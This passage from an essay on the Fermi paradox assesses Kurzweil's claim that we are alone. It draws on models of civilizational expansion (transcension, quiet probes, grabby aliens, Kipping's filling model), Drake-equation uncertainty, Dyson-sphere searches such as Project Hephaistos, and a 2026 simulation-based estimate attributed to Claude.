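A civilization could also settle the galaxy with much slower growth than the word "exponential" suggests. Going from one star to 100 billion takes about 37 doublings. If this happens in ten million years, each doubling takes about 270,000 years. At a hundredth of that pace, the civilization would still finish in a billion years, a tenth of the galaxy's age. So growth that is slow by human standards can't explain the silence unless it stops almost completely before the civilization has spread far.

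Collapse after a wide expansion is no easier to accept. Hanson expected that once a civilization had spread beyond the reach of any single disaster, neighbouring colonies would resettle any places it lost. Haqq-Misra and Baum suggest that the remains of a collapsed civilization, or small probes sent by a slowly growing one, may lie undiscovered in the solar system. They correctly conclude that the silence rules out only civilizations that expand quickly and survive, which is a narrower conclusion than Kurzweil's. But they don't explain why no civilization in a crowded galaxy would manage even the very slow growth that would be enough.

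### Turning inward or fading from view

The futurist John Smart accepts that technology accelerates but denies that this leads civilizations outward. His transcension hypothesis is that they move towards ever denser and more efficient computation, and the title of his 2012 paper includes the claim that they "invariably leave our universe". He proposes that civilizations share this direction of development, so his explanation doesn't depend on millions of separate decisions to stay at home.

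Kurzweil answered in 2011 that every civilization would have to leave in this way, and that the signals it had sent before leaving would remain. His own figures make the second point weak. If a civilization broadcasts for 200 years before it leaves, the generous column of his Drake calculation gives about 250 civilizations broadcasting in the galaxy, down from 1,250,000, and the cautious column gives 0.025. Even 250 transmitters among 100 billion stars would be easy to miss.

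A more serious problem with Smart's explanation is that it requires everyone to leave. Hanson (1996), in *The Great Filter*, a message to a mailing list, had already objected that people absorbed in virtual worlds would still want more hardware to run them. He saw no reason why every member of every such society should lose interest in matter and energy, when one exception would probably be enough to start an expansion. A strong tendency to turn inward is plausible, but Smart needs it to hold without exception, because the sky would not be empty if a tiny minority kept expanding.

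Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, also turns Kurzweil's acceleration against him, this time by denying that advanced civilizations are conspicuous. He assumes that we can detect a technology only while its level K lies between a minimum and a maximum. If K grows exponentially at rate α, the time it spends in that range is

τ = (1/α) × ln(Kmax/Kmin)

Garrett takes the maximum to be a million times the minimum, which is about 20 doublings. A technology that doubles every 25 years is then detectable for about 500 years, one that doubles every five years for about 100, and one that doubles every year for about 20. The size of the range matters little, since raising the factor from a million to 10^15 makes the window only two and a half times longer. Garrett finds some support in our own history, since we have moved within 50 years from a few powerful broadcasting antennas to billions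 of weak digital devices.

This is a good explanation for missing radio signals, and a better one than Kurzweil's 2005 book allowed. But the upper limit is an assumption. Even a civilization that has outgrown radio must give off waste heat, and Garrett recommends searching for the heat of very large structures. His model does not explain why we see no civilization that uses a star's whole output, unless civilizations never build on that scale.

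### Quiet expansion

Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, accepts in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) that machines will spread between the stars, but argues that their expansion need not be conspicuous. His threshold is a self-extending industry beyond the home planet, in which AI systems design, build and repair equipment from local materials with little help from living beings. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years away from it.

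Past that threshold, sending probes takes very little energy, and a civilization would not need to enclose a star to do it. A ten-kilogram probe at 1 percent of light speed carries 4.5 × 10^13 joules of kinetic energy, about what humanity now uses in two seconds. By launching one probe a year for 10,000 years, a civilization could reach each of the 10,000 or so star systems within 100 light-years. If each probe that arrived produced two or three more, probes would occupy between a million and a billion sites within a few million years. They could carry archives, genomes and instruments, lie dormant for long periods and copy themselves only under strict limits.

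Ivliev uses the low cost of backups to answer those who expect civilizations to stay at home. The astrophysicist Sergey Popov argued in May 2026 that AI advisers would reject galactic expansion as a project of prestige or romance. Ivliev replies that this objection doesn't apply to backups. Let V be the value a civilization places on its long-term survival, p the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy everything in one place, and c the cost of the backups. Sending them is rational if pV > c, and c is tiny. Even a civilization that computes inward, as Smart expects, could still lose its home. Only a few civilizations have to accept this reasoning for the argument to hold.

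He concludes that old, stable civilizations with such an industry probably never arose in the part of the galaxy from which they could have reached us. But his argument that probes would be quiet weakens the evidence for this conclusion. If the probes are small and dormant, our failure to notice any is weak evidence that none are here, and he concedes that searches for artefacts in the solar system are underdeveloped. Every civilization would also have to keep all its probes hidden, which would take the same universal restraint that he finds implausible elsewhere. His point about minorities applies to quietness too, because if values differ enough for some civilizations to expand, they probably differ enough for some to expand loudly.

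Kurzweil's claim that no civilization far ahead of us has spread to our part of the galaxy therefore survives, since he needs to assume only that one civilization among many would expand. His claim that advanced civilizations are impossible to miss does not hold for all of them, so the silence is only weak evidence against a few quiet ones, or against any that never reached machine expansion. His optimism does not follow either. Tomaswick (2026), in *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, suggests that Ivliev's paper could mean either that we are among the first to come this far, or that the move from industry on a planet to industry in space, which humanity has not yet made, is hard to survive.

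## Later models and searches, 2013 to 2026

Nearly all of the billions of civilizations in Kurzweil's argument would live in other galaxies, so their absence here means little unless machines can travel between galaxies. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated what such a journey would require. Their probe carries a 30-gram self-copying payload, including its AI and manipulator arms. Launchers in the home system accelerate the probe, so it needs fuel only for braking, the step that Kurzweil left unexplained. The probe would weigh 35 tonnes at launch if it used nuclear fission to brake from half the speed of light, or 5 kilograms if it used antimatter to brake from 99 percent of light speed.

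Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that starting to colonize the whole reachable universe would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in six hours. Humanity would need about 14 billion years to use that much at its present rate, so only a civilization close to type II could easily supply the energy. But they calculate that probes from millions of galaxies could have reached us by now. This makes it harder to argue that civilizations are common and that we happen to live in a galaxy without any others.

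### Ranges instead of single values

Kurzweil's two results from the Drake equation differ by a factor of a million. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the uncertainty is far larger, and that the paradox comes from ignoring it. They give a simple example with nine factors, each of which could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the midpoints gives one civilization per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and the chance of an empty galaxy is then about 4 in 10^44. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 percent of the time, because some draws include several very low values.

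They then did the same with the Drake equation. They gave the lifetime of a civilization, for instance, a range of 100 years to 10 billion. The rate at which life begins has by far the widest range. Its median is one origin per habitable planet, but its standard deviation is 50 powers of ten, because nobody knows how improbable the necessary chemistry is. The average result is 27 million detectable civilizations in the galaxy, while the median is 0.32. Before taking the silence into account, Sandberg and colleagues put the probability that we are alone at 52 percent for the galaxy and 38 percent for the observable universe. Their calculation does not depend on a Singularity or on any assumption about probes.

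Their next step was to add the silence, in several versions:

| Evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No signals from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within about 60 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No type III civilization in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No settlers have ever reached our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

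The absence of alien settlers changes the result far more than failed radio searches, which barely affect it. But this holds only if we assume that civilizations settle the galaxy, which is Kurzweil's fourth premise. Someone who accepts that premise can be nearly certain that we are alone in the galaxy and fairly confident that we are alone in the observable universe.

The figures in the first row depend heavily on the assumed range for how often life starts. A median of one origin per planet and a spread of 50 powers of ten already imply a 42 percent chance that life starts on fewer than one habitable planet in ten billion. When Sandberg and colleagues set every other factor to its most optimistic published value, they still got a 41 percent chance of an empty galaxy. The calculation therefore shows that an empty galaxy should not surprise anyone this uncertain about the origin of life,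 but it can't show that the galaxy is empty. When they sampled other researchers' published values instead, the probabilities fell to 30 and 10 percent.

The paper also supports Kurzweil's optimism about our future. The silence lowers the median estimate for the origin of life by a factor of 7 to 10^37, depending on the evidence used, but it lowers the median estimate for the lifetime of civilizations by at most about a factor of two. Most of the great filter would then lie behind us. This conclusion holds only if the early steps remain the most uncertain.

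### Grabby aliens

The Drake equation does not describe how civilizations spread. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, modelled the spreading directly. A grabby civilization expands at a steady speed, visibly changes what it occupies, and prevents new civilizations like ours from arising there. It keeps its territory unless another grabby civilization displaces it. The model has three parameters, and Hanson and colleagues fit each to an observation:

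- **The number of hard steps, n.** A hard step is one that would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are n of them, the chance of completing them all by time t grows as t^n. As in Hanson's example of the locks, the successful cases spend about the same time on each hard step, however difficult it is. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear on Earth, which suggests 12 steps, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left here, which suggests 4. The paper uses 6 as its middle value and 3 to 12 as its plausible range.
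- **The timescale, k.** This sets how early grabby civilizations begin. Hanson and colleagues assume that humanity has some chance of starting one soon, and so treat today's date as a random draw from the dates at which they begin.
- **The expansion speed, s.** The model implies that grabby civilizations already occupy a large part of the universe. At low speeds, their territories would look enormous in our sky, many of them larger than the full moon. Since we see none, the speed is probably more than half the speed of light.

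With these values, grabby civilizations now control 40 to 50 percent of the universe. They arise about once per million galaxies, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expand too, they will meet another grabby civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

Hanson and colleagues accept most of what Kurzweil believes about expansion, but they conclude that other civilizations probably exist now, unseen because their light has not reached us. They agree with him more closely about our own galaxy. In their middle case, even one other civilization would have arisen here only if there were more than 10,000 quiet civilizations for each one that becomes grabby. Humanity's chance of expanding would then be less than one in 10,000. Kurzweil thinks our chance is good, so by this model he should expect no other civilizations in our galaxy,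 even as they spread through the rest of the universe.

The model's main support is that it explains why we are so early. Most stars will outlive the Sun, some lasting about two thousand times as long, and under a t^n law advanced life is much more likely to arise late. Without grabby civilizations, more than 99 percent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and planets stay habitable for less than 50 billion years. Grabby civilizations would prevent these late arrivals by occupying the space first.

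*A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) questions whether there are any hard steps. The physicist Brandon Carter inferred them in 1983 from the late appearance of humans in Earth's habitable lifetime, assuming that the timescale of evolution is unrelated to the lifetime of the Sun. Mills and colleagues propose that complex cells, animals and humans each needed surface conditions that took billions of years to develop, and that each may have evolved fairly predictably once the conditions were right. They present this as a testable alternative to Carter's model, not a refutation. If they are right, the t^n law loses its basis, as do our apparent earliness and the estimate of how soon we will meet another civilization, which both depend on that law.

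*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends Carter's model partly by arguing that it gives the simplest explanation of the Fermi paradox. That is a reasonable point in its favour, but anyone who uses the silence to support the model can't then use the model as independent evidence about the silence.

### Why fast expansion leaves an empty sky

One part of the grabby model does not depend on hard steps. If a civilization at distance D starts to expand at speed v, its first light reaches us after a time D/c and its machines after D/v. We could see it coming for a period of

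D(1/v − 1/c)

If a civilization a billion light-years away expanded toward us at half the speed of light, it would arrive a billion years after the light from the start of its expansion, but at 99 percent the delay would be only about 10 million years.

The same reasoning gives the share of civilizations that we could see before they arrive. Ignoring cosmic expansion, a civilization that began t years ago is visible if it lies within a distance ct, and has already arrived if it lies within vt. The share of visible civilizations that have not yet arrived is therefore 1 − (v/c)³.

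| Expansion speed | Warning time at a billion light-years | Share of visible civilizations that have not yet arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 9 billion years | 99.9% |
| 50% | 1 billion years | 88% |
| 90% | 110 million years | 27% |
| 99% | 10 million years | 3% |

Kurzweil assumes speeds near the bottom of the table. At 99 percent of light speed, 97 of every 100 civilizations whose light could have reached us would already be here, and humans would not have evolved. Almost any observer would therefore see an empty sky, whether the universe holds few civilizations or many. So the faster the expansion he assumes, the less an empty sky shows about distant galaxies. If civilizations expand at a tenth of light speed, an empty sky is much better evidence that they are rare, as long as their expansion is visible.

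### Kipping's model

The astronomer David Kipping left hard steps out of his 2026 model, along with any assumption about what expanding civilizations look like. Each galaxy launches self-replicating probes at some small constant rate λ, and the probes spread at speed u and make every galaxy they reach unable to produce new observers. In a static universe with n galaxies per unit of volume, the fraction f of galaxies filled after a time T is

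f = 1 − exp[−λT − (π/3)nλu³T⁴]

The λT term covers launches from within the galaxy, and the other term covers arrivals from outside. Probes launched a time s ago have by now filled a sphere of volume (4π/3)u³s³. Adding up the launches over all values of s from zero to T gives the fourth power of T, so the universe stays nearly empty for a long time and then fills quickly. Going from half full to 99.9 percent full takes ten times as many launches, or the same launch rate for about 1.8 times as long.

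Kipping's main calculation includes the expansion of the universe. Assuming launches became possible 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, probes moving at a tenth of light speed would have filled half the universe by now if one galaxy in a million had launched any. At nearly light speed, one galaxy in a billion would be enough. The static formula, with today's density of galaxies, gives about one in 350,000 for the slower probes. The main calculation needs fewer launches because galaxies used to be closer together. Kipping told Williams (2026), in *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life*, that he was surprised a tenth of light speed was enough, because he had expected cosmic expansion to isolate most galaxies from one another.

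These figures quantify Kurzweil's objection that billions of civilizations would not all stay at home. If an average galaxy has produced a thousand civilizations, the low end of the SETI assumption, fewer than one in a billion of them could have launched probes at a tenth of light speed without filling half the universe. For probes at nearly light speed, the limit is one in a trillion.

But our existence may not rule out a full universe. Even if probes had filled 99.9 percent of it, observers would still arise, but only in the remaining gaps. Kipping concludes that under the self-sampling assumption, which treats us as a random draw from the observers who exist, our existence gives little reason to prefer an empty universe to a nearly full one. Kurzweil's anthropic step relies on the same selection effect, so it can't support his conclusion that nobody exists elsewhere.

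The self-indication assumption (SIA), which favours hypotheses with more observers like us, is worse for Kurzweil's argument. Kipping supposes that observers arise at a rate proportional to λ, so their number is proportional to λ(1 − f), that rate multiplied by the space still open to them. The number is largest when f is about 63 percent, with probes in more than half of all galaxies. Kipping offers this as a rough guide because it leaves out how the numbers change over time. We cannot conclude from either rule and our own existence that there is nobody else.

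### What the searches could have found

Kurzweil's argument also requires advanced civilizations to be easy to detect. Radio searches have hardly tested this. According to Caltech Alumni, astronomers have examined only a few thousand star systems over a wide range of frequencies, out of more than 100 billion in the galaxy. Even the best searches could detect a transmitter broadcasting in all directions across the galaxy only if it used about 10,000 times as much power as all of humanity. According to Mills and colleagues, most SETI researchers therefore consider the silence weak evidence and do not find it puzzling.

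This reply is right for civilizations like ours, and it agrees with Sandberg and colleagues' table, where radio silence adds only one percentage point. It is weaker against Kurzweil's type II civilizations, which could power such a transmitter with less than a billionth of their energy, though they might not build one.

Waste heat is a better test. A Dyson sphere, a swarm of structures that collects a star's light, would glow in the infrared. Ellery's *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) reports that two infrared space telescopes, IRAS and ISO, found none. The largest recent search is Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) reports that in 2024 the project picked out seven candidates from about 5 million stars within 300 parsecs (roughly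 1,000 light-years). All seven are small red stars that give off more infrared light than expected, as if structures around them were absorbing roughly 7 to 17 percent of their light.

In 2025, the James Webb Space Telescope looked at two of the seven. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found that the extra infrared comes from distant dusty galaxies that appear about one arcsecond from each star. The earlier infrared survey could not separate objects less than about six arcseconds apart, so it recorded each pair as a single source. Such a close alignment is very unlikely for any one star, but we would expect a few among 5 million stars. Zackrisson and colleagues think it entirely possible that faint galaxies of this kind explain all seven candidates, though nobody has yet counted how common they are. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper with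 the same main title, found that the stars themselves are ordinary and have no clear explanation for the other five candidates.

The search therefore found no confirmed Dyson spheres, but it covered only about one in 20,000 of the galaxy's stars. Even if a perfect search found none among 5 million stars, the whole galaxy could still contain up to about 60,000, at 95 percent confidence, so they are not necessarily "impossible to miss". The result does count against civilizations that build Dyson spheres around one star after another, because they would probably have reached our neighbourhood too.

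Evidence about whole galaxies bears more directly on Kurzweil's argument. Sandberg and colleagues cite an infrared survey of 100,000 galaxies that found no civilization using more than 85 percent of its galaxy's starlight. Only a small number of the galaxies could contain one that uses more than half. Type III civilizations that stay in their own galaxies must therefore be very rare. The survey is weaker evidence against civilizations that spread between galaxies, because the galaxies are then not independent tests. In the grabby model, a single territory usually holds more than 100,000 galaxies, and the whole sample could lie in one gap between territories.

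None of these searches would detect the quiet probes that Ivliev describes. Ellery thinks the solar system has been neglected as a place to look, but expects traces of mining on asteroids to be hard to distinguish from the effects of natural processes.

### An estimate from October 2026

The AI model Claude combined most of this evidence in *Where is everybody?* (October 2026), an analysis commissioned by Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI. Claude simulated 2 million universes, drawing the unknown quantities at random from wide ranges, and kept those that fit the timing of life on Earth, the absence of visible visitors, the lack of rebuilt galaxies and 60 years of radio silence. Under its main assumptions, the analysis gave a 73 percent chance that no other civilization has ever arisen in the Milky Way and that none is on its way here from another galaxy. It gave a 16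 percent chance that others arose here but never kept spreading, and an 11 percent chance that a civilization did spread and is still on the way, hidden or unnoticed.

The 73 percent came more from the starting assumptions than from the evidence. Before applying any evidence, Claude gave a 47 percent probability to humanity being alone in the galaxy and 36 percent to the galaxy having been obviously settled. The observations cut obvious settlement to less than 1 percent and left the other possibilities in nearly the same proportions, so the probability of being alone rose to about 47 out of the remaining 64, or 73 percent. The probability of Kurzweil's larger claim, that nobody else exists in the visible universe, rose from 26 percent to only 39 percent.

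Claude's main estimate draws no conclusion from the fact that we exist. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), which does, the chance that we are alone falls below 1 percent. When Claude reran the analysis 400 times with randomly varied assumptions, the typical result was a 56 percent chance that we are alone. With the assumptions behind other well-known views, the model gives results from 13 to 94 percent. For someone sure that life starts easily, the most likely explanation is that other civilizations exist but never left home.
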